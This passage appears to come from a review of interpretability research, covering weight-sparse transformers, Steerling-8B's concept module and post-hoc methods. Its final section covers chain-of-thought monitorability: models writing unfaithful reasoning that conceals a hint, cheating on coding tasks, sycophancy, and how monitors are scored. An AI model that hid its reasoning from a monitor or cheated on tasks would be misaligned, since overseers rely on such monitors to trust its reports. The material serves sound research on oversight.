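Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same prediction loss. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider, so that the same number of nonzero weights could be spread over more neurons, made the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

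Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The team also tried to replace each node's range of values with just two levels, which would make the node easier to describe. By that measure, models with more nonzero weights tended to be more interpretable, so circuit size captures only part of what makes a network understandable. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, whereas GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

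A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of comparable capability, both to train and to run. The delay of about 2.9 to 4.3 years calculated earlier assumes that frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year and that this ratio stays the same for models far larger than any the team trained. Even after that delay, an answer that costs one cent from a dense model would cost between one and ten dollars from a sparse one.

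Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units called tensor cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its tensor cores and only about 60 trillion on its other units. A block can be as large as 128 by 256, or 32,768 numbers. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered, a block of that size contains about 33 of them, so nearly all the numbers the chip moves and multiplies are zeros.

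A program can instead pick out the nonzero weights and use the slower general-purpose cores. The team found this faster when fewer than 1% of weights were nonzero. But training also has to work out which weights to keep, and the usual calculation for that multiplies two dense matrices, so the zeros don't speed it up. Special chips would help only to a limited extent, because they would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, which takes up room that a dense chip can use for arithmetic.

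The figure of 100 to 1,000 partly reflects unfinished engineering. Gao and colleagues prioritized fast experiments over efficient code, and they see considerable room for improvement. The 2026 paper *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* describes software that exploits irregular patterns of zeros to speed up both training and use on modern chips. But those zeros are in the activations (the values a network computes as it runs), so the result doesn't carry over directly to sparse weights.

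The OpenAI team expects sparse models to remain less efficient than dense ones even with better software, and it rules out training an interpretable frontier model this way. It suggests building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, in the hope that patterns found there also occur in larger dense models. If sparse models at that level still needed 100 to 1,000 times the training compute of dense ones, matching GPT-3 would take about 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is a lot of compute for a research tool.

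### Bridges to dense models

The team also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They kept the dense model fixed and trained the sparse model along with a set of translators called bridges. Before each attention block and each MLP, one half of a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half does the reverse.

The bridges are trained to translate accurately. The sparse model is also trained so that hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, make the same predictions as the original dense model. This pushes the sparse model to do similar work to the dense model at each stage, while ordinary training would only push it towards similar answers.

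The researchers tested the idea on a dense model with four layers. They gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel as if the mark had been single. When they translated the change through the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. In a second test, they gave the model the line "return True" and changed a channel as if the line had been "while True", which needs a colon. The dense model's probability of writing a colon rose, though less steeply.

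Two hand-picked channels in a tiny model are weak evidence, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. To save compute, they suggest training a bridged model on a narrow range of text, such as text involving deception or refusals. This approach would leave most of a frontier model unexplained but might still help a developer argue that the model was safe in one respect.

### Doubts about pruning

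In 2026 a researcher in Anthropic's fellows programme published a replication on LessWrong, using models trained on short English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but several tests suggested that pruning could produce a readable circuit that works differently from the full model.

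One task was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she", and a circuit of about ten nodes was enough. The fellow then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, a nonsensical task that the model had never learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these new answers more than 95% of the time.

The number of possible circuits makes this less surprising. If a model has 10,000 nodes, there are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 of them. Having so many candidates helped in the search for short rule lists, but it is a problem here because the researcher wants the circuit that the model actually uses, and a circuit's good score is not enough to show that it is the right one.

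Some nodes also played different roles in the pruned circuits than in the full model. In one pruned circuit, a node responded to questions and helped choose the punctuation, but in the full model its value did not indicate whether a sentence was a question. In another case, the full model used attention to find the name in a sentence, while the pruned circuit paid equal attention to every token and got the same information from nodes that responded only to names.

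The circuits could also fail where the full model succeeded. For a sentence such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should continue with "him". The fellow pruned only on sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can solve all of these by using the second name to predict the pronoun of the opposite gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the circuits they produced were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences.

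Part of the problem may be a step that rescales the activations just before the final prediction. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so this step enlarges them more than in the full model. A few nodes that originally influenced the answer only slightly can then appear to determine it. When the fellow fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger, though some still failed on the same-gender sentences.

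The replication usually set unwanted nodes to zero, while OpenAI froze them at their averages. The fellow thought using averages might give more faithful circuits, but that this would take about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. OpenAI also checked that deleting a circuit from the full model ruined its performance on the task. Gao and colleagues say their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test, which replaces a supposedly irrelevant node's value with values it takes on other text.

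The replication is therefore evidence against the pruning algorithm, but it provides little evidence about whether sparse training makes networks easier to understand. It does weaken support for the 16-fold figure, since pruning produced both sets of circuits being compared. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because a prediction based on it came true in the unpruned model.

### Reading one weight at a time

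In a later experiment without pruning, described in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. For example, one weight in OpenAI's model mattered when the current word was "import" or "from".

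They then tested the best rule on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%. A rule that applied to more than half of all tokens did not count, because it would be too broad to be informative. The stricter version required a rule to succeed reliably on ten more samples of text.

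| Model | Weights passing on new text | Weights passing the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 5% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. They vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The work's 2026 ICML conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the less strict figures.

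This is better evidence than circuit size that sparse training itself helps, because the test does not depend on a chosen task or a circuit. Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model failed the stricter test. Some of them may have a clear role that the rules could not express, since the rules were mostly based on one or two neighbouring tokens. A successful rule also describes only when a weight matters. It does not show what the weight computes, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge.

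### Attempts to cut the cost

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still lists the heavy compute and the limit of tens of millions of nonzero parameters as open problems. Several teams have tried to get similar benefits with less compute.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained dense model and replaces each weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so a researcher can switch it off and see what changes.

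The conversion covered all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2. The converted model's loss was 3.90 at first and fell to 3.44 after some retraining. A model trained with OpenAI's method and the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, while training with OpenAI's method used 2.884 billion, about 140 times as many. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally good. On the other two, deleting the circuit from the model trained with OpenAI's method did almost no damage, which suggests that pruning had missed the relevant parts.

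Anyone who already has a dense model gets this saving, but the token count excludes the tokens used to train that model. The comparison also used a much less sparse model than OpenAI's sparsest, with about a third as many nonzero weights as the original had weights. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices. They warn that the units sometimes interact and need not each have a single meaning.

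*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also modifies already trained models, with sizes up to 7 billion parameters. Its method removes all but about 0.4% of the attention connections between tokens while keeping the original loss. This makes it easier to see which tokens affect which others, but leaves the weights dense.

Another option is to limit how many neurons are active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active for any token. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to predict which passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times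 as many MLP neurons as the dense one. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant, but they have tested this only in models this small.

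## Steerling-8B, a language model that predicts through concepts

OpenAI's sparse transformers need so much compute because the team wanted people to be able to trace individual connections throughout the network. Leaving the network dense and making only one layer readable takes less compute. The company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Just before it predicts a word, Steerling expresses its internal state as a sum of concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing".

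Guide Labs announced the model in February 2026, in *Steerling-8B*, as the first inherently interpretable language model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the design in full and argue that what a model loses by being interpretable does not grow with scale. They work for Guide Labs, so the tests of Steerling discussed here are the developer's own.

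Steerling is a concept bottleneck model, a type that Koh and others introduced in 2020 for classification. The original version scores a fixed list of named concepts and predicts its answer from those scores alone. A bird classifier, for example, might score wing colour and beak shape and then pick a species. Gao and colleagues note in their survey that such models often lose accuracy, because information that fits none of the concepts can't reach the output.

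Later designs added a side channel for that information. The side channel recovers accuracy, but if it carries nearly all the information used for predictions, the model is as opaque as one without named concepts. So a good benchmark score for such a model means little unless we also know how much its predictions depend on the named concepts.

### Where the concepts come from

No existing list of concepts covered the full range of text that a language model trains on, so the company built one with a system called Atlas. Atlas cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had a language model tag each passage with short phrases, which produced about 14 million different tags. It grouped these into 80,000 clusters, threw out about 17,000 incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts. Nearly all describe subject matter. About 80 cover tone, 38 references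 to demographic groups and 8 categories relevant to alignment.

A smaller model with about 0.6 billion parameters then labelled all 11 billion passages in the training text. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so labelling 1.5 trillion tokens took about 2 × 10²¹ operations. That is 2 to 3% of the 7.6 × 10²² operations that Madsen and colleagues report for training Steerling.

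The labels are noisy. A language model rated their relevance to new passages at an average of 2.94 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the team counted any score of 2 or more as a success. Nine human annotators looked at words typical of each of 100 concepts. They recognised a single concept in 55% of their responses and considered the words incoherent in 17%. In a second test, covering 34 concepts, people rated Atlas's names higher than names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). Atlas seems to be good at naming concepts, but the tests covered a tiny share of the list, and some entries may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

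Each label applies to a whole passage and doesn't mark which words express the concept. During training, Steerling gives the concept an activation between 0 and 1 at each token, and the program combines them as if they were independent probabilities:

activation for the passage = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

If 100 tokens each have an activation of 0.01, the value for the passage is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. The model can therefore largely match a label with faint activations everywhere, without locating the concept. Later in training, the team added about 400 million tokens of data with token-level labels.

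### Splitting a prediction

At each position in a text, Steerling's transformer layers produce a list of numbers, h, much as any language model's do. The concept module divides it into three parts:

h = n + u + r

Here n is a sum over the named concepts. Each concept has a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the module multiplies by the concept's activation before adding it to the sum. The second part, u, is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, which Steerling learned without labels. The residual, r, is what remains of h after subtracting n and u.

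A language model scores a candidate for the next token by multiplying each number in h by that token's matching weight and adding up the products. It can do this separately for n, u and r, and the three sums add up to the same score.

For example, suppose that h is (2.4, 0.2) and that the only active named concept is "publishing", with activation 0.8 and embedding (2, −1). Then n is (1.6, −0.8). If u is (0.5, 0.6), r must be (0.3, 0.4). Let the score for "paperback" be the first number and the score for "problem" the second:

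| Candidate | Named concept | Unnamed concepts | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "paperback" | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| "problem" | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If these were the only two candidates, "paperback" would have a probability of e^2.4/(e^2.4 + e^0.2), or 90%. A user who wants the model to avoid the topic of publishing could subtract the concept's whole contribution. That leaves scores of 0.8 for "paperback" and 1.0 for "problem", so the probability of "paperback" drops to 45%.

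But the subtraction also raised the score of "problem", which has nothing to do with the request. In a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, such boosts could fill the text with irrelevant words, and Madsen and colleagues saw this happen with their own publishing concept. Steerling therefore subtracts only the positive contributions. In the example, the score of "problem" stays at 0.2 and "paperback" has a probability of 65%, which would fall to 27% if the subtraction were doubled.

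Steerling's full suppression method also pushes the internal state away from the concept in earlier layers. That can change every part of the later calculation, so a user can't work out the full effect from the original table.

The split is exact because the residual, r, is defined as whatever the other two parts miss. The three parts would add up to h even if the concepts were random. How much each part contributes matters more, and Guide Labs used several training penalties to influence this. One penalises wrong concept labels, another trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and a third discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. The training program also randomly removes some of the residual so that the model learns to rely on it less.

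This also helps explain why the design could lose little capability. A hard bottleneck discards information, but Steerling's finished module passes all of h to the output, so any loss of capability has to come from the extra training goals or from the parameters and compute devoted to the module.

Users can also steer the model by strengthening a concept. The team tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts, and a language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 on both how strongly it expressed the concept and its quality. After the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, compared with 0.91 and 1.59 for describing the concept in the prompt. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however much the team strengthened them.

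Further training, including practice at responding to steering, raised the two scores to 1.25 and 1.06. Quality was still much lower than in the earlier prompting result, so prompting seems better than steering for someone who just wants a fluent paragraph about publishing.

### How much the named concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues calculate a measure called concept contribution by adding the absolute sizes of the named and unnamed contributions to a score and dividing by the total for all three parts. For "paperback" in the example, this gives (1.6 + 0.5)/2.4, or 87.5%. Steerling averages 87.6%, and the version trained to follow instructions averages 89.3%.

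These figures count the unnamed concepts as well as the named ones. If the contributions in the example were swapped, with 0.5 from the named concept and 1.6 from the unnamed ones, the result would still be 87.5%, but the named share would have fallen from 67% to 21%. The same problem applies to the "over 84%" in Guide Labs' release post. A high figure means that the residual is small, not that people can read most of the prediction, particularly as there are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. Someone could study and name the unnamed concepts later, but that would be post-hoc explanation.

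In a small-scale experiment, the team trained a model without the residual, which raises concept contribution to 100% by definition. Capability suffered enough that they kept the residual in Steerling. But according to the release post, removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results can be right, because a model may need the residual to learn well but not to do well on particular tests once it is trained. Multiple-choice tests may also hide some of the damage, because the model only has to rank a few given answers.

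A named concept can encode information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call concept leakage. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a "sports" concept might also encode information about gender. The model would correctly show that "sports" raised a score, but a reader would draw the wrong conclusion about why. To limit leakage, the Steerling team often replaced the model's own concept activations with the labels early in training, so that the rest of the model could not rely on the extra information. They phased this out by the end of training because a model in use has no labels.

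The team also tested whether each concept favours words that fit its name. A language model rated how well the tokens that a concept's embedding boosts most match the name, on a scale from 1 to 5. Steerling averaged 3.77, where 3 means many of the tokens are off-topic and 4 means minor noise. This test can catch a badly named concept, but a sports concept could pass it and still carry information about gender.

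The layers that compute the concept activations are as opaque as those of any other transformer. A user can see that the publishing concept made "paperback" more likely, but not why the model detected publishing. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

To measure how the concept module affects performance, the team trained four families of models. Two predict the next token, and two use diffusion, as Steerling does. A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens, and Steerling writes by filling in blocks of 64 tokens. In each pair, one family has the concept module and the other doesn't. Both use the same kind of data and the same basic network, so comparing them comes close to isolating the module's effect.

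For each family, the researchers chose four compute budgets, trained four to six sizes of model at each, and estimated the lowest loss that each budget could buy. They fitted a power law to those four points. They also fitted a formula to all the models in the family:

L = L∞ + A/Pᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became. The table gives the main results, with the exponents converted into the fall in loss for ten times the compute.

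| Family | Fall in loss per tenfold compute | L∞, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, ordinary | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token, with concepts | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion, ordinary | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues think the smallest concept models did unusually badly because the module was far too big for them, which makes the later improvement look steeper than it is. They therefore don't believe the literal reading of these figures, that concept models improve faster than ordinary ones and will eventually overtake them.

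Given these intervals, the fits provide little evidence about very large models. A loss of 0.14 would mean giving the right token a probability of about 87% on average, which is hard to believe for ordinary text. For the diffusion models, L∞ can also shift by about 1.5 depending on how the loss is estimated, so only comparisons within a pair are safe.

Madsen and colleagues describe the result as a "small, fixed" offset. They are referring to a difference in exponents, which makes the gap between two models change with scale, and here the gap shrinks. If the steeper slope comes from the handicap on the smallest models, nobody yet knows what happens once that handicap is gone. The fits are evidence against a disadvantage that grows quickly within the range tested, but they don't establish a constant disadvantage beyond it. The exponents also don't determine k, the number of times as much compute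 a concept model needs to match an ordinary one.

The experiments also covered a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. The budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for the ordinary models, a factor of about 17, and from 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²⁰ for the concept models, a factor of about 31. Steerling used roughly 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets.

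Steerling provides one check on the forecasts. The formula, fitted only to smaller concept models, predicted a loss of 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, which is 4% higher and corresponds to about a 1.8-fold difference in compute under the power law for this family. A simple straight-line extrapolation did much worse, predicting 2.25. Because this check compares a concept model only with other concept models, it shows that their performance is fairly predictable but not how an ordinary model would have performed.

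The strongest argument that the concept module's overhead will stay low is that its share of the parameters shrinks as the model grows. With a fixed list of concepts, the module grows in proportion to the width of the network, while the rest of the network grows with the square of the width and with the number of layers. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone and about 4% in Steerling. Madsen and colleagues expect it to make up less than 1% in frontier models.

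But they also hope to expand the list to millions of concepts. If the module grew in proportion, ten times as many concepts would raise its share of an 8-billion-parameter model from 4% to nearly 30%. A fixed list would keep the module small, but a more capable model would still be explained with the same concepts.

### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues also report that larger training budgets made their models more interpretable on all four of their measures. The models identified the labelled concepts more accurately, separated named from unnamed concepts better, relied less on the residual, and had concepts that matched their names more closely. Model size mattered most for the first two measures and the amount of text for the last, so no single balance between model size and text is best for all four.

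The team measures the overlap between named and unnamed concepts with a score for which lower is better. Steerling itself scored 1.55, which was better than the 2.16 forecast from compute alone but much worse than the 0.62 forecast from parameters and tokens separately. The second forecast was based on a better fit to the smaller models.

The overlap also rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, and it reached 2.86 after instruction training. Overlapping groups make it harder to tell which one is responsible for a prediction. More training can evidently make a model less interpretable in this respect, even if larger models tend to be more interpretable.

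### Steerling against other models of its size

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average performance of six comparable open models, each of which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. The models are Llama 2 7B, DeepSeek 7B, Gemma 1 7B, LLaDA 8B, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The team took these models' scores from published reports instead of rerunning the tests.

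| Test | Steerling-8B | Mean of the six others |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 70.3 | 77.7 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 64.2 | 74.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 46.4 | 58.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 52.3 | 54.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.4 | 43.9 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 8.0 | 16.9 |
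| Average | 51.6 | 57.8 |

The average gap is 6.2 points, or 10.7% of the others' mean, so the claim is roughly right. But the other models fall into two groups. Steerling beat Llama 2 (48.2) and DeepSeek (49.3), while the other four averaged between 60.0 and 67.3. Its score is 23% below the best of them. The gap also varied widely by subject. Steerling trailed by 12.5 points on MMLU and solved fewer than half as many of the harder mathematics problems, but it slightly beat the mean on GSM8K.

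Testing methods may explain part of the difference. On ARC-Challenge, OLMo 2's reported score is 79.8, while the other five are between 45.9 and 53.2. A gap that large suggests the OLMo team may have run the test differently.

The gap widens after instruction training. On a different set of six tests, the instruction-following version of Steerling averaged 33.6. Five similar models averaged between 27.9 and 55.4, with a mean of 45.4. Steerling was 26% below that mean, so the figure of about 10% applies only to the base model.

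These comparisons don't isolate how much performance Steerling-8B loses by being interpretable. It was trained with a fraction of the compute, so it would probably score lower even if the concept module did not reduce performance. It is also a diffusion model, while most of the comparison models predict tokens from left to right. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the group, averaged 61.8.

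Some of Steerling's weakness came from mistakes that had little to do with concepts. During the main run, the team gradually hid more of the text, up to about 80% of the tokens, and the model's MMLU score fell by roughly a quarter from its peak. The training text also contained little mathematics or code. Training on a further 150 billion tokens, with a better mixture and less hidden text, raised MMLU from 29.8 to 46.4 and GSM8K from 14.0 to 44.4. Measuring how much the concept module lowers scores at this size would require training an ordinary diffusion model with 8 billion parameters on the same text.

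### A claim of no loss and a measured price

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, make a bolder claim. They argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Barbiero, who led the work, is at IBM Research. (He also commented on a draft of the Steerling paper, so the two projects are not wholly separate.)

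Their theory starts from a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and it sets three conditions for a model to be interpretable to that user:

- The model and the user must mean the same thing by each concept. If enlarging an apple raises the user's rating of its size, it must raise the model's rating too.
- Fixing the concepts must fix the output. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture should make no difference.
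- The model must combine concepts in ways the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails, even if each condition is clear.

A designer can encourage interpretability by penalizing violations of these conditions during training, or guarantee it for every input by building the conditions into the network. Barbiero and colleagues report that language models built the second way performed as well as equivalent opaque models.

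Steerling does not meet the second condition if the user's vocabulary consists of the named concepts, because the unnamed concepts and the residual can change the output while every named concept stays the same. Whether it meets the third depends on how much the user is willing to read. Up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to each token, and few people would read 160 contributions for every word.

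The theory gives good reason to think that transparency need not limit what a network can express. Whether a designer can find such a network with reasonable resources, and whether the right vocabulary of concepts exists, are separate questions. Matching other models' performance on one set of tasks can't settle them for harder tasks.

Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, measured the accuracy lost to interpretability on one task, natural language inference (NLI). In NLI, a model reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers trained the same small language model twice, once on the original sentences and once on lists of simple facts extracted from them. They call the difference in accuracy the price of interpretability.

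In one example, the first sentence describes two young girls playing soccer in a park, and the second says that the children are outdoors. The system breaks the sentences into facts such as "girl CapableOf play" and "child AtLocation outdoors". It then gets background knowledge from a public database, such as "girl IsA child" and "park AtLocation outdoors". The classifier uses only these facts to conclude that the second sentence follows from the first. If the answer is wrong, a person can look for a false or missing fact, fix it and run the classifier again.

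On SNLI, a dataset of simple image captions, the version trained on facts was 89.7% accurate, 1.9 points below the version trained on text, so it made about 23% more errors. On ANLI, which people wrote to fool language models, it was 9 to 14 points less accurate. ANLI questions often depend on a date, a comparison or a subordinate clause, which are hard to express with a fixed set of 28 relations. Adding 600,000 training examples improved the ANLI results by only 0.6 points, so Boufouss and colleagues attribute the gap to the format rather than a shortage of data.

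This comparison isolates the effect of the constraint much better than Steerling's benchmark table does. A single overall figure for the performance lost to interpretability would be misleading, since the same design lost several times as much on harder text. The design is also only partly transparent, because opaque language models extract the facts at the start and draw the conclusion at the end. A person can check all of the classifier's input but can't follow how it reached its answer.

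### Explaining ordinary models afterwards

Post-hoc methods avoid most of these drawbacks because they don't change the original model. Developers can train the most capable model possible and study it later. They can also apply these methods to existing models, whereas the Steerling recipe works best if the concepts are included from the start of training.

The sparse autoencoder is a popular tool meant to undo superposition. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the earlier example of two neurons and three features, an autoencoder that had learned the directions of A, B and C could list the three features separately.

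The list is usually approximate. When A and B occur together, their sum is (½, √3/2). An autoencoder that may use two features can represent this exactly as A + B. If it may use only one, its best approximation is half of A or half of B. Half of A is (½, 0), which leaves an error whose squared length is three-quarters of the original's. Allowing more features reduces the error but gives people more to read.

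This error doesn't affect the model if researchers only look at the features. But to make its predictions depend on those features alone, they have to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This passes the error to later layers, which can make the predictions worse. Adding the error back restores the original performance, but the model again relies on something nobody has explained, much like Steerling's residual.

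A more basic doubt is whether the model uses these features. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features. They also cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and others in which random versions of autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests. A convincing list of features is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model uses them.

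Probes have a similar weakness. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's internal state, and it may detect information that the model never uses. In some experiments, probes recovered information with high accuracy from randomised representations.

Another method removes part of the input, such as a word, and measures how the output changes. The result can be misleading if the model was never trained on inputs with parts missing, because the change may have little to do with the word itself. Madsen and colleagues argue that all these problems arise because ordinary training does not require a model to be explainable.

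They are promoting an alternative, and the evidence is more mixed than they suggest. Gao and colleagues note in their survey that researchers can get more faithful results by changing an internal component and measuring the effect on the output. But such experiments produce many small findings that are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

Post-hoc methods can also find things that nobody thought to look for. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and safety-relevant behaviour. Steerling's named concepts come from a list drawn up before training, and a harmful behaviour missing from it could appear only among the unnamed concepts or in the residual. The pneumonia researchers learned about chest pain only because their model showed a pattern they had not anticipated.

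Ordinary models may also become easier to study as they grow. Madsen and colleagues cite work showing that larger autoencoders find more and finer features. They also cite a 2026 study by Dravid and others in which recurring groups of neurons were more selective in larger models. If that trend continues, the case for redesigning models would weaken somewhat.

Steerling itself depends on post-hoc methods for some of its explanations. To show which words in a prompt mattered, it uses integrated gradients. This method replaces a word's embedding with that of the "hidden" marker, moves it in small steps back towards the real word, and averages how sensitive the output is along the way. Hidden words appear throughout Steerling's training, so the starting point is a kind of input it was trained on, which is an advantage over most language models. But the steps in between are blends of the marker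 and the real word, which Steerling was never trained on.

Steerling's feature for tracing an output to training data finds passages that resemble the output, but Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused it. To learn why Steerling detected a concept, researchers have to examine the dense layers that computed it, with the same imperfect tools they use on any other transformer.

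## Keeping a model's written reasoning readable

Steerling and OpenAI's sparse transformers needed new designs, but many ordinary language models already write out their working in readable text before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Developers train models to produce it because it improves the answers, so any transparency it offers requires no extra design work.

Writing out its reasoning improves a model's answers partly because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A model with 60 layers can apply only 60 layers of calculation in sequence before it has to produce a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a model can't work out 17 × 24 in one pass, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408, and anyone reading can check those intermediate results.

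But the text need not be complete or faithful. The model can do any reasoning that fits into the 60 layers without writing it down. If a physics question comes with a note that a professor favours answer C, the model may switch from B to C because of the note and then write a plausible physics argument without mentioning the professor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) cite several studies that found such unfaithful reasoning. In one of their own tests, they change the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and check whether the answer changes too. If it doesn't, the answer did not depend on that conclusion.

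Monitorability is a less demanding standard than faithfulness. It is how well an observer can use the chain of thought to predict something specific about the model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on the professor's note. A chain of thought that mentions the professor but skips most of the physics is a poor account of the calculation, but an observer can still use it to judge whether the model relied on the note.

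### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In each, a second language model, called the monitor, looks at what the first one wrote or did and makes a prediction about it. The evaluations are of three kinds:

- In intervention tests, researchers change something, for example by adding a hint to a question, and see whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed.
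- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome tests concern a property of the output that researchers can measure reliably, such as whether a model cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict that property.

The main score, which Xiong and colleagues also use, is

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity.

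Sensitivity is the share of cheating that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of honest work that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms when cheating is rare. If a model cheats on 100 of 100,000 tasks, the monitor that scores 0.72 catches 80 of those cases but also flags 9,990 tasks where the model didn't cheat. A person would have to read about 126 flagged tasks to find each case of cheating.

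OpenAI found most of the frontier reasoning models it tested fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers. More computing time also helped the monitor more when it could read the reasoning. The results varied by subject, and monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

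The OpenAI team could also learn more by asking a model afterwards whether it had used a hint or done anything "sketchy". The model's reasoning about that question helped the monitor more than its reply did. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, but the method is attractive because a company needs to generate the extra text only when it wants a closer look.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models of the time did well. Emmons and colleagues warn that the method measures ordinary behaviour and can't replace tests with models trying to avoid detection.

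### The monitorability tax

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Larger models can do more computation in their layers before writing each token, so OpenAI suspected that they would be harder to monitor than smaller models of the same capability. To test this, it trained models whose pre-training compute varied by a factor of 100, gave them all the same reinforcement learning, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort.

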